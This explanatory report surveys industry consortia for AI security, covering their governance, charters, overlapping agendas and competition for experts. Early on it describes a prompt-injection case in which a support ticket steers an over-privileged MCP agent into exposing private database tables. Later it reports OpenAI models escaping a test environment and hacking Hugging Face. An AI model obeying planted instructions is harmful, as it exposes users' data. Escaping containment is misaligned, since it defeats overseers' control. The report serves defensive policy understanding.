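# Industry consortia for AI security and the competition among them for the same experts

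## What the bodies are and how they work

Companies that build, sell or defend AI systems do some of their security work through consortia, which are bodies that several companies fund and staff to work on a shared problem. They are also called coalitions or alliances. Most produce guidance, specifications or software that anyone may use. Some are older than the present wave of AI and have added it to their existing agenda, while others, such as the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), have appeared since 2023. Nearly all rely on specialists whose main job is elsewhere, usually at a member company that also wants their time.

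A case involving Supabase, a database hosting company, illustrates the problems the consortia work on. Supabase's customers can connect an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through software tools, to their databases. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI developer Anthropic created for linking models to outside tools and data. Researchers showed that an outsider could misuse this connection by writing instructions into a support ticket. When a developer's agent later reads the ticket during routine work, the model treats the text as a command, and because the agent has far more access to the database than the job needs, it exposes private tables. CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a guide to such threats, presents the case as a demonstration, while *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), an academic survey of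 MCP security, counts it as a real-world data leak. The weakness is real in either case, but CoSAI's wording is more careful.

The trick works because a language model receives everything as one stream of text, including the operator's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's support ticket. Nothing in the model's design marks the ticket as mere data.

No single company can close that hole. Model developers can train their models to resist planted instructions, but CoSAI warns that such controls are "not ironclad". The protocol's maintainers can tighten a specification that leaves authentication optional. The developer of the MCP server (the program that gives the agent access to the database) can offer fewer and narrower tools, and the customer can give the agent an account that sees only some tables. The maker of the agent software can require a person to approve each action, though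 people who see many requests start approving them by reflex. Even if one of these parties does its job well, data can still leak because another did not. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), likewise relies on a combination of careful implementation, clearer protocol specifications and better validation tools.

Some failures can be fixed by one company alone. In May 2025 a flaw in the service of Asana, which sells project-management software, let data cross between customer organisations and affected up to 1,000 enterprises. Asana could repair it without outside help because the fault was in its own service. CoSAI sorts 34 threats to MCP into seven that come from the protocol's design, eight familiar ones that take a new form there, and 19 conventional ones. The case for joint work is strong for the 15 threats that MCP creates or changes, but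 weaker for the conventional ones, where decent advice already exists.

People often confuse three questions about these bodies: who does what, how much expert time the work takes, and what it changes. The Open Secure AI Alliance, for instance, which the chipmaker NVIDIA launched with more than 35 partners, had passed 120 member organisations by August 2026, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. That growth is good evidence that companies want to join, but it doesn't show how many hours their engineers give or whether any of them now builds an agent differently.

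### Who pays, who votes and who may attend

A security coalition is a group of companies that pays for a secretariat and writes security guidance together. CoSAI's *Join Us* page lists annual dues from $1,300 for a university or non-profit trade association to $70,000 for a premier sponsor; a company with 2,000 or more employees can also join for $31,500. Each sponsor gets one vote on the governing board, whatever it pays. Premier and founding sponsors may also name someone to the technical steering committee, which oversees the work and reserves a few seats for people from outside the sponsoring companies. Any engineer can attend the working meetings and contribute for free. The work produces mostly guides, and some software.

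Open-source foundations are non-profits that host freely usable software and specifications, funded largely by member companies. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which is part of the Linux Foundation, charges more than CoSAI and ties votes more closely to what members pay. Its published fee for premier membership, which includes a board seat, is $250,000, or $270,000 for a company new to the Linux Foundation. General members pay between $5,000 and $50,000 and elect one representative for every ten of them, up to three. The board sets the budget, but each project's maintainers (the engineers with the right to accept changes) decide what goes into the project, and OpenSSF states that membership has no effect on those decisions. Working groups are open to non-members. The board still has influence through the budget, since a project with funding for an audit or a paid engineer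 tends to get further than one without.

A frontier-lab forum is much more closed, because its members are the companies developing the most capable AI models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists six: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy such models at scale and that it has a record on safety. Members pay the fees and their representatives make up the board, according to the forum's *Our mission* page. The forum publishes papers and also runs a private exchange of warnings among its members.

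Standards bodies, such as OASIS Open, which hosts CoSAI, have formal rules for drafting, commenting on and approving technical standards. Companies pay to join OASIS's technical committees; one tier on its *Join a Technical Committee* page costs between $9,500 and $27,000, depending on headcount. The whole membership makes the final decision on a standard in a 14-day ballot, with one vote per organisation. According to OASIS's *Specification Lifecycle* page, it takes at least five months for a document to go from its first public review to approval as a standard. Approval gives the document a formal status that contracts and purchasing rules can cite.

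An Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC, serves a single sector, such as banking or health care. Member organisations usually pay dues and choose the board. ISACs exclude outsiders because members will describe an attack on themselves only to people they trust. They issue a steady flow of warnings, many of which are out of date within days, while the other bodies produce documents meant to last.

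In a government-convened consortium, the agency makes the final decisions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up its AI consortium in 2024. Companies, universities and non-profits join by signing a research agreement and contribute expertise, and NIST decides what to publish under its own name. Members can argue for changes to a text but cannot outvote the agency.

The main bodies in AI security fit these types with some rough edges.

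| Body | Founded | Host | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) | July 2024 | OASIS Open | Security coalition |
| Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) | 2020 | Linux Foundation | Open-source foundation |
| OWASP AI projects (AI Exchange; GenAI Security Project) | 2022; 2023 | OWASP Foundation | Open-source foundation, volunteer-run |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 2008 | Independent non-profit | Security coalition |
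| MLCommons | 2020 | Independent non-profit | Closest to an open-source foundation; builds benchmarks |
| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | Independent non-profit | Frontier-lab forum |
| NIST AI Consortium | 2024 | NIST | Government-convened consortium |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | 2026 | Linux Foundation support; NVIDIA convened it | Security coalition |

The host supplies staff, legal rules and a name that belongs to none of the competitors. A neutral name matters to a company that wants its rivals to join. Google's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* says the company spent about a year assembling CoSAI before placing it under OASIS. NVIDIA's alliance used the Linux Foundation similarly, although StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the founders.

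### What rivals may discuss

Members of these bodies often compete directly, and competition law limits what they may agree among themselves. The Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbid agreements between rivals that restrict competition. Fixing prices and dividing up customers are the clearest violations, but sharing unreleased product plans or agreeing to boycott a supplier can also get companies into trouble. Describing an attack technique or publishing an open, optional guide is normally safe. The bodies therefore keep to an agenda and remind people of the rules. For example, ToIP's *2025-12-11 AIM WG Meeting Notes* (2025), from a Linux Foundation group that works on digital trust, include a notice that attendees must keep to the agenda and avoid anything antitrust law prohibits. According to Frontier Model Forum's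 *FMF Information-Sharing* page, the labs exchange information only about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, under an agreement of March 2025. Companies also cannot respond to a shortage of experts by simply agreeing not to hire each other's staff, since US authorities may prosecute a bare no-poaching pact as a crime. A coalition that ordered its members to hold back products until they met a joint guide would take a greater legal risk than one that only recommended the guide, which is probably one reason so much of the output is voluntary.

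### How a workstream produces a document

Workstreams, also called working groups, do the drafting, and each produces one line of documents or software. At CoSAI, which makes its procedures public, the governing board decides which workstreams exist, and the technical steering committee sets a roadmap for each. Workstream 4, which covers secure design for AI agents, wrote CoSAI's MCP guide.

A new topic in that workstream starts as a proposal on GitHub, a site for sharing code and documents. The proposal template, which OASIS hosts, has a field for the expected effort, which can be "small" (a few days of writing), "medium" (a week or two) or "large" (several weeks). Another field is for any framework or paper that already covers the subject, so the group can notice overlap early if the proposer knows the subject well enough to fill it in. The proposer then writes to the mailing list. If nobody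 objects within three days, the workstream's chairs decide. Up to this point, only the proposer, the chairs and any list members who read the proposal have spent time on it.

Drafting takes a lot of time. According to CoSAI's *Onboarding information for new Workstream members*, groups usually meet weekly or every two weeks and work on shared drafts in between, and participants must sign a licence agreement before editing. Under the workstream rules that CoSAI (2024) adopted, anyone proposing a major change must allow at least seven working days for comments, after which silence counts as consent, a practice known as "lazy consensus". This lets busy people skip changes that don't concern them, but it also counts specialists who had no time to read a draft as having agreed to it, and nobody can tell whether they actually approved.

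The guide credits four workstream leads, three editors and 21 contributors. Of those 28 people, 26 appear with an employer or a company email address. IBM supplied six of them, and Anthropic and Dell three each. CoSAI does not pay its authors, but most of them are salaried by a company that has agreed, or at least not refused, to let them spend working hours on this. Anthropic's position was unusual because it had created the protocol under review, and one of its employees was among the three editors. Its involvement gave the group knowledge it could hardly have found elsewhere, but also let Anthropic help describe the weaknesses of its own design.

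When a draft is ready, the workstream's leads first secure the contributors' agreement. The steering committee and the governing board then have the same five days to review it. A majority of the full committee must vote in favour before the board holds a call for consensus, which lasts three to five days. OASIS's *Open Project Rules* (2022) also require fourteen days' notice to all contributors before the board acts on an official release. Even if they ran one after another, these periods would total about a month, so most of the time needed to produce a guide goes into writing it.

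Reviewers work on the same terms as the authors and come from much the same group. CoSAI expects every steering committee member to take part in at least one workstream. Its public overview also lists David LaBianca of Google, one of the guide's editors, as co-chair of the governing board, which gives final approval. The rules allow this and the roles are public, so it isn't improper, but it makes the approval less of an outside check than five separate steps would suggest. A body with more qualified people to choose from could more easily give these jobs to different people.

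The board approved the guide on 8 January 2026 and OASIS announced it on 27 January. OASIS staff help with voting and publicity at this stage, and sponsors' dues pay for that kind of support. OASIS (2026) credited contributions from across CoSAI's sponsors and partners in the announcement and named ten premier sponsors. Five of the ten (EY, Meta, Microsoft, Snyk and Zscaler) have nobody on the guide's list of leads, editors and contributors. Their staff may have commented in meetings or voted on the board, but a sponsor's name in a release is poor evidence that its engineers wrote the guide.

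The guide still takes hours of work after publication. MCP's maintainers issued a revised specification in November 2025, some six weeks before the board approved the guide, and by mid-2026 CoSAI's second-year review listed a second version of the guide among its forthcoming work (CoSAI, 2026).

Other bodies organise the work differently. Both leaders of the working group on the Cloud Security Alliance's *MCP Security* page are alliance staff, so some of the coordination is paid work. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, relies on volunteers and aims to move quickly. *Securing AI's New Frontier* (Sotiropoulos, 2025) argues that expert communities can respond to something like MCP while formal standards are still being developed. Sotiropoulos helps to run OWASP's AI security project and is hardly neutral, but the five-month minimum at OASIS supports the point about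 speed. Moving faster makes review harder, because a volunteer group has to find people who understand the protocol, did not write the draft and are free that month, and there may not be many of them for a protocol barely a year old.

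## How charters divide the work

Because so few people can review a document on a new protocol, the consortia have good reason to avoid duplicating each other's work, and some have written down how they plan to avoid it. Founders write charters and scope pages before most of the work starts, so these documents show plans better than results. They are still the best evidence of each body's purpose and of where two bodies planned to do the same work.

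### CoSAI's charter and its four workstreams

CoSAI states its limits more explicitly than most consortia. Its charter describes the scope as "broad by design", covering the secure building, integration, deployment and operation of AI systems. Examples include model theft, poisoning of training data, attacks that recover private information from a model, and prompt injection, the trick used in the Supabase case. The charter excludes misinformation, hallucinations, bias, hateful content, and the use of models to write malware and phishing messages, all of which it classes as "content safety".

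That exclusion leaves a large area to other bodies, but its boundary is unclear. The charter puts "scaled abuse prevention" in scope, and an early list of CoSAI's planned outputs included advice on preventing abuse of public language models. Using a chatbot to write ten thousand phishing emails could therefore be in scope as large-scale abuse of a public model, or out of scope as the generation of phishing content.

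CoSAI's charter set up three workstreams, and the coalition later added a fourth on agents. Workstream 1 covers the AI supply chain, which is everything that goes into a model before a company uses it. It examines who trained a model, whether they did so in a secure and auditable way, and whether anyone has tampered with it since. The plan was to extend SLSA, a scheme for recording how software was built, to AI models. Workstream 2 covers what security teams should invest in as attackers get better models. It has interest groups on telemetry (records of system activity) and zero trust (verifying every request, wherever it comes from).

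Workstream 3, on risk governance, covers the widest range of topics. Its original job was to produce a taxonomy of risks and controls, with a checklist and a scorecard. By mid-2026 it also had a group on code written with AI assistance and another on shared responsibility, the question of whether the model provider, the company deploying the model or the customer is responsible for a given control. Workstream 4, which wrote the MCP guide, has smaller groups on agent credentials, how developers build agents, and agents that handle images and sound as well as text.

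The charter also says that CoSAI aims to work with other organisations "to avoid duplication and overlap of efforts". It lists OpenSSF, the Cloud Security Alliance, the Frontier Model Forum, the Partnership on AI (a non-profit on responsible AI) and the AI Alliance (a group IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI development). CoSAI expects these arrangements to concern particular topics and leaves the details to the working groups.

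This approach is defensible because nobody in 2024 could have known which topics would overlap, and two engineers who understand model signing will probably agree on a boundary faster than two boards would. But the people writing a guide must also use their limited hours to find out who else is writing one, contact them and reach an agreement. A CoSAI workstream also cannot bind anyone at OpenSSF, and the clause offers no remedy if the other group carries on regardless.

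CoSAI has since made a more formal arrangement, announcing in its second-year review (CoSAI, 2026) that OWASP, the AI Alliance and the Cloud Security Alliance had joined its technical steering committee. OWASP is not among the five organisations in the charter, even though it was publishing on the flaws of language-model applications before CoSAI existed. CoSAI's claim that their participation "ensures" alignment between organisations is too strong. A seat on the committee lets the Cloud Security Alliance hear early about CoSAI's plans, such as the second version of the MCP guide, but it doesn't oblige either organisation to drop its own work on MCP.

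CoSAI releases its documents under a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt them with credit, so copyright does not prevent another body from reusing a CoSAI text and spending its time on something else. But the charter leaves members in control of their own work. Google's Secure AI Framework, for example, stays separate from CoSAI's work, and Google decides whether to contribute any of it. A member can therefore join CoSAI and keep its own competing framework.

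### OpenSSF and the bodies that write for developers, auditors and buyers

OpenSSF's overview, *AI/ML Security Working Group*, describes the group's focus as securing the machine learning supply chain "from data to deployment", which is very close to CoSAI's Workstream 1. The group has produced a specification for signing models, a white paper on securing machine learning pipelines and a free course. It also has two interest groups. One, SAFE-MCP, works on agent security. The other works on cyber reasoning systems, programs that find and repair software flaws with little or no human help, and wants to use them on important open-source projects.

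The overview doesn't describe how the group differs from others. It has no exclusions like CoSAI's and no list of neighbouring bodies, so readers have to infer the difference from what the group makes and for whom. It mostly produces specifications, tools and training that people who maintain or use open-source software can apply directly, while CoSAI mostly writes guidance for companies deploying AI. The two still overlap, since OpenSSF publishes white papers and CoSAI's charter allows for software.

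SLSA shows why the relationship between CoSAI and OpenSSF is hard to judge from documents alone. OpenSSF hosts SLSA, and CoSAI's founders planned from the beginning to extend it. This could be a good division of labour, in which OpenSSF maintains the general scheme and CoSAI works out how it applies to models. It could also lead both groups to write about provenance in parallel. The later history of model signing lets us check whether it did.

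The overlap on paper is clearer for coding assistants. OpenSSF has published a guide to the instructions developers should give them, with contributors from Microsoft, Google and Red Hat, and OpenSSF's course covers secure development with AI. CoSAI's group on AI-assisted code covers secure generation and review, tooling patterns and hardening. A developer who wants to use a coding assistant safely could reasonably go to either body. Their work might still be complementary if OpenSSF keeps to instructions and CoSAI to the review that follows, but neither has announced such a split.

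OWASP organises its AI work around the people who build and test applications. Its GenAI Security Project publishes a ranked list of the most serious risks in applications that use language models, a separate list for agents, and a guide to red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The OWASP AI Exchange is a larger catalogue of threats and controls, and its contributors pass material to formal standards committees. Both projects aim to cover whatever a developer may run into, so their contents span several of CoSAI's workstreams. For example, poisoned datasets, stolen models and hijacked agents all belong in the catalogue.

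The Cloud Security Alliance writes more for cloud customers and the auditors who check providers. Its 2025 AI Controls Matrix has 243 control objectives in 18 domains, and the alliance runs a registry where providers publish assessments of their security. Auditors need controls they can mark as met or not met, while developers need to know how an attack works and what to change in the code. The alliance and OWASP can therefore both publish guidance on poisoned training data without one replacing the other, though each needs someone who understands poisoning.

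MLCommons builds benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems. Its first benchmarks measured the speed of AI hardware and software, and it later moved into safety. Its AILuminate benchmark sends a chat model prompts in twelve categories of hazard, including violent crime, hate and weapons of mass destruction, and grades the answers. Much of this is the content safety that CoSAI ruled out, so the two bodies divide their subjects about as clearly as any in the field. The division is less clear when MLCommons tests how well models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, because defending against jailbreaks takes some of the same skills as defending against prompt injection.

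### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is meant to identify good safety practice and support standards, advance research on how to assess the most capable models, and share information. It concentrates on severe risks to public safety and national security, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. It has six current members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it, and Amazon and Meta joined later.

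CoSAI focuses mostly on how a company can keep attackers out of its AI systems, while the forum focuses mostly on what a model could help an attacker do to everyone else. Both groups address model theft. A thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) gets its capabilities and can remove its safeguards, so the forum has written about protecting weights. CoSAI's charter lists model theft first among its example risks.

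CoSAI once planned to cover more of the forum's subjects. Its early list of possible outputs for Workstream 3 included "responsible scaling policies", the labs' term for commitments that tie stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. The publications CoSAI listed in mid-2026 include nothing of the kind. The workstream may have decided to leave the subject to the labs, or nobody may have had time to write about it. Either way, a count of overlaps based on the planned outputs would include one that never came about.

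### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In 2026 three of the forum's founders began planning another body for much the same companies. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who on 14 July proposed a US-led organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recount in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that he modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded body that oversees US brokers. Three days after his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

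OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By then, the government's role was shrinking. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

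As with FINRA, the industry would pay for the planned authority and write its rules. But FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, and US law requires nearly every broker who deals with the public to belong to it. The planned authority would have no comparable supervisor, and no law would require labs to join. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the reports do not set out the authority's enforcement powers. Unless members agree to penalties in advance, a lab that dislikes a finding could presumably ignore it or leave.

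*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), an article in Chinese on The Information's reporting, gives the fullest account of the proposed work. The authority would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would turn the labs' existing voluntary commitments into specific practices and set qualifications for independent auditors. It would also write the benchmarks for determining which models are advanced enough to need evaluation.

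In September it was still undecided whether the authority should run tests itself, so the division of work between it and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is unsettled. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, already runs such tests. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that CAISI would evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and that it had renegotiated earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Some people in the labs' working group think CAISI lacks the resources for the testing that frontier models now require and want to add further tests to those CAISI runs, but there is no agreement on who would run which tests.

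The worry about CAISI has some basis. Its director resigned in July after three months, leaving it without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). It also seems to have been renamed since. In October the British government's AI institute mentioned a US partner called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which is probably CAISI.

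A second testing body would not quickly increase the number of people who can test frontier models. Hassabis argued that industry should provide most of the funding, partly "to attract world-class technical talent". An authority funded by the labs could easily draw that talent away from CAISI, worsening the shortage that justified creating the authority. The effect would be better if it paid for training or recruited people who now work on other things.

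The names under discussion for science adviser show how few experts there are to choose from. They include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The working group had not formally approached everyone on its lists, so the names only indicate whom it was considering. If chosen, Barnes would advise a body that sets qualifications for evaluators such as METR, and Christiano would advise both that body and CAISI, whose respective roles are still unsettled. For chief executive, the three companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

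The harshest critic has been Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere. He accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, and argued that the dispute is over who writes the rules and who gets to take part. The reported design partly supports this charge. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough, and the authority would set that threshold. The working group had not decided who could be a member, so a company in Cohere's position couldn't tell whether it would have a vote on rules that might later bind it.

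Other critics object to self-regulation itself. Bill Gates said in September that it is not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised the labs' ability to police themselves. A person who had been involved in the Frontier Model Forum's work raised a more practical doubt, pointing out that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. The forum's aims already include standards. The plan's supporters answer that the authority would be able to test models and act on the results. That is a good reason for a new body only if its members give it those powers.

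The case for an industry body rests partly on distrust of a government regulator. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argued that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and auditing, which a regulator under White House control would not provide. This argument supports independent oversight, but a body that three labs design and pay for would have to establish its independence through its membership rules and choice of leaders.

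There were also few alternatives to the authority. The draft executive order for a public body had stalled because it lacked support inside the administration. 李 also links its failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards within the industry before the government did any more. Any argument for a federal regulator over the authority has to take into account what Washington was willing to do in the autumn of 2026.

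By early December there was no public sign that the authority had launched, but Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had signed an accord with the White House. Under its first deadlines, reported by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. The labs will therefore choose their auditors before the authority has decided what qualifies anyone to be one. The commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a comment from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a route to self-regulation but found that it left important questions unanswered.

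Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, is moving into the same area. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out a plan to work with the labs on good practice, which could later inform formal standards. The institute doesn't intend to impose requirements, but it will need the labs' safety staff to help write and test its advice. So will the forum, and the authority if it opens.

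### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA and its partners announced the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, about two months before the news of the authority's plans. *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) lists Adobe, Cisco, Microsoft, SAP and SpaceX among the launch members. The alliance aims to build a shared set of open tools for defending software and AI agents, and plans to put much of its effort into finding, fixing and disclosing vulnerabilities in AI products.

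The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* argues for open systems because defenders can examine a model and the software around it to find out how it fails, adapt it, and run it on machines they control. They can then share what they learn, and others with the same components can use their fixes. Open tools also keep working when a company changes its model or its supplier.

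Days before the launch, news broke that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese model whose weights can be downloaded, because the safety filters on comparable American products limited their usefulness. This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a capable model without such filters. We can't conclude much from it about whether open models make the world safer on balance, since attackers can download them too. Gene Moody of the security company Action1 said of the alliance that once a model runs on someone's own hardware, that person can remove or retrain its safety controls. NVIDIA wants openness paired with strong safeguards, but that doesn't really answer Moody's objection that users can remove the safeguards.

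The alliance also holds that discussion of AI safety has concentrated too much on the model. It divides an agent into seven layers, from the model down to the hardware, with separate layers for identity and policy, for blocking an action at the affected system, and for recovery afterwards. This approach fits the Supabase problem, in which the agent's excessive access did as much harm as the model's failure to reject malicious instructions. It also covers the same subject as CoSAI's Workstream 4 and OpenSSF's SAFE-MCP group. The alliance names OpenSSF as a partner for shared standards and builds on some of its work.

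Muncaster found no clear reason why Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had stayed out of the alliance. Commercial interest is a plausible but incomplete explanation. The alliance argues that when many organisations can build on capable models, rivalry extends "to chips, applications, and services". NVIDIA sells chips and benefits when many companies develop and run models, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to models whose weights they don't release. However, NVIDIA called in its announcement for closed and open frontier models to work together, and Microsoft joined even though it sells access to closed models.

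The absence matters most for the alliance's first proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, which is separate from SAFE-MCP. SAFE would collect reports of AI incidents and near misses in confidence, warn those affected and turn repeated failures into recommended controls. The Frontier Model Forum already runs an exchange among its members, and the planned authority would write reporting rules. OpenAI could therefore report an incident to the forum but not to SAFE, while a bank that finds a flaw in its own agent might report it only to SAFE. Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief of the software company Exabeam, wanted the major model developers involved, along with agreed rules on who is liable when an agent exceeds its authority.

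On 14 September The Linux Foundation (2026) announced that the alliance was joining it. A neutral host could make it easier for the missing labs to join. The move also gave the alliance the same host as OpenSSF, so the two should now find it easier to coordinate with each other than with CoSAI, which has a different host. A common host could also merge two groups whose work overlaps, though nothing in the alliance's stated plans suggests a merger.

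### The NIST AI Consortium

NIST's consortium began as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 200 organisations, and became the NIST AI Consortium in 2026. The new name omits "safety", as CAISI's had the year before. NIST originally divided the members into five groups: risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red teaming, and safety and security.

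These subjects overlap with those of nearly every other group, but the consortium is distinct because NIST publishes the result. Buyers and regulators often treat NIST guidance as a reference, so an expert who can improve a NIST text may do more good there than by working on several industry guides. For the same reason, companies want their own people to take part, which adds to the demand for those experts.

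### Where the agendas meet

The table shows each body's role in addressing six problems. A dash means that none of the documents and products described above gives the body a role, though its members may still have worked on the problem.

| Body | Supply chain | Agents | Model theft | Dangerous capabilities | Incident sharing | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | Workstream 1 | Workstream 4 | In scope | Cyberattack only | Response guide, no exchange | Planned red-teaming advice |
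| OpenSSF AI/ML group | Main subject | SAFE-MCP group | – | – | – | – |
| OWASP AI projects | In its lists | Separate list | In its catalogue | – | – | Red-teaming guide |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Controls | MCP group | Controls | – | – | Assessments of providers |
| MLCommons | – | – | – | Weapons prompts | – | Main subject |
| Frontier Model Forum | – | – | Advice on weights | Main subject | Among members | Research on methods |
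| Standards Authority (planned) | – | – | – | Tests under discussion | Reporting rules | Standards and auditors |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Safe model formats | Main subject | – | – | Proposed exchange | Scanning tools |
| NIST AI Consortium | – | – | – | Founding group | – | Founding groups |

The testing column has the most entries, but it overstates the overlap. MLCommons grades a model's answers to fixed prompts, while an assessment in the Cloud Security Alliance's registry covers a provider's controls. A frontier lab's test for biological risk needs specialists whom neither of those requires. The people who do these jobs are therefore only partly interchangeable.

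Real competition for the same experts seems more likely in work on agents and the supply chain. The same five bodies cover both topics, and both need people who know how developers build and connect this software. Model theft gets less attention. Four bodies cover it, mostly as one item in a longer list. This may be because protecting weights falls largely to the few companies that hold valuable ones, and they have reasons not to describe their defences in an open working group.

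Differences in subject explain some of the boundaries between consortia, most clearly the one between CoSAI's security work and MLCommons's tests of content. OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and OpenSSF can all reasonably cover the supply chain because a developer's list, an auditor's control and a signing specification differ in audience and type. These divisions help readers more than authors, since all three products need someone who understands how a model file can carry malicious code, and the same person may be invited to work on all of them.

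Business interests are behind the most recent split. The planned authority comes from three labs that sell closed models, while the Open Secure AI Alliance comes from a chipmaker that benefits from open ones. Their leaders also disagreed over whether to create a federal body. Both groups would collect or regulate incident reports and influence what counts as a secure AI system. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, suggested that many of the new initiatives are trying to set industry standards before governments legislate. If Strand is right, agreeing on a boundary won't end this kind of overlap, because each side wants its own definition of a secure AI system.

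These entries don't show how much work each group does. CoSAI's Workstream 1 has a place in the charter and a maturity model on the list of forthcoming publications, but neither shows how many people attend its meetings. Workstream 4, which produced the guide to MCP, isn't in the founding charter. An interest group can also stay on a web page for months after its last meeting because removing it takes effort. Meeting minutes, records of who edited a draft and the dates of finished documents are better evidence of activity. They also show who did the work and whether the same names appear elsewhere.

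## How far the same companies and people recur across bodies

Membership lists are the easiest records to compare because most bodies publish them. In August 2026, Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, made the widest comparison so far, covering 18 AI security initiatives (Zenity, 2026). Google and Microsoft each took part in ten, and Anthropic in eight. Seven of the 18 initiatives were working on agent security.

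### How Zenity counted

For each initiative, Zenity recorded the stated aim, the founders and backers, and what had been released rather than only announced. It put six initiatives under standards and good practice, four under government coordination, three under defending infrastructure, three under open-source tools, and two under information sharing and testing. A company's total is the number of initiatives it takes part in. Zenity noted where a company belongs only to a work stream within a larger effort, or where the evidence of participation is weaker, but the totals count every initiative equally.

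The choice of initiatives affects the ranking. Some of the 18 are more like one company's programme than a consortium. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses AI to find software vulnerabilities, and Microsoft announced EXTRA, an alliance for outside red teaming. Each company presumably gets a point for its own programme. The 18 also include China's state-run work on AI security standards, which Chinese companies and research institutes draft, so the American companies had little chance of scoring there. Zenity left out Project Tapestry, an effort to train open models jointly, because it aims to keep advanced AI from concentrating in a few firms or countries and isn't a security project. Including it would have added a point each for IBM and Meta. A slightly different list could erase Google's lead of two over Anthropic, though a difference as large as ten initiatives to two is clearly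 meaningful.

Four of the newer initiatives had no public roster:

- Gold Eagle, a US government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities
- Microsoft's EXTRA
- NIST's Agent Standards Initiative
- the AI work of the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which was recruiting more than 40 companies in banking, energy, water and transport

Because some rosters are missing, Google's total could be too low. The missing rosters may also list many banks and utilities that appear nowhere else, in which case including them would make the field look less concentrated. Zenity concluded that a few companies often lead but many others are present.

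Zenity counted seven bodies working on agent security: CoSAI, OWASP, MLCommons, the Cloud Security Alliance, NIST's initiative, the Open Secure AI Alliance and China's standards committee. It counted the same number working on general standards for securing models and systems. Zenity found no working group shared by the six agent security bodies outside China, and recommended a small industry body to keep track of who is doing what.

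Zenity sells products for securing agents, so it gains when buyers think the subject is urgent and the advice confusing. Its seat on CoSAI's board and membership in the Open Secure AI Alliance give it a good view of the field, and readers can check many of its company totals against published rosters. Its finding about coordination needs qualifying. In April 2026, four of the six bodies (CoSAI, OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and NIST) helped found MOSAIC, a group for sharing their scopes, roadmaps and planned documents, according to SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026). MOSAIC covers AI security in general. MLCommons was not a founder, nor was the Open Secure AI Alliance, which did not yet exist. So Zenity is right that nobody coordinates all six on agents, but most of them had at least agreed to compare plans.

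### Working out the overlap from rosters

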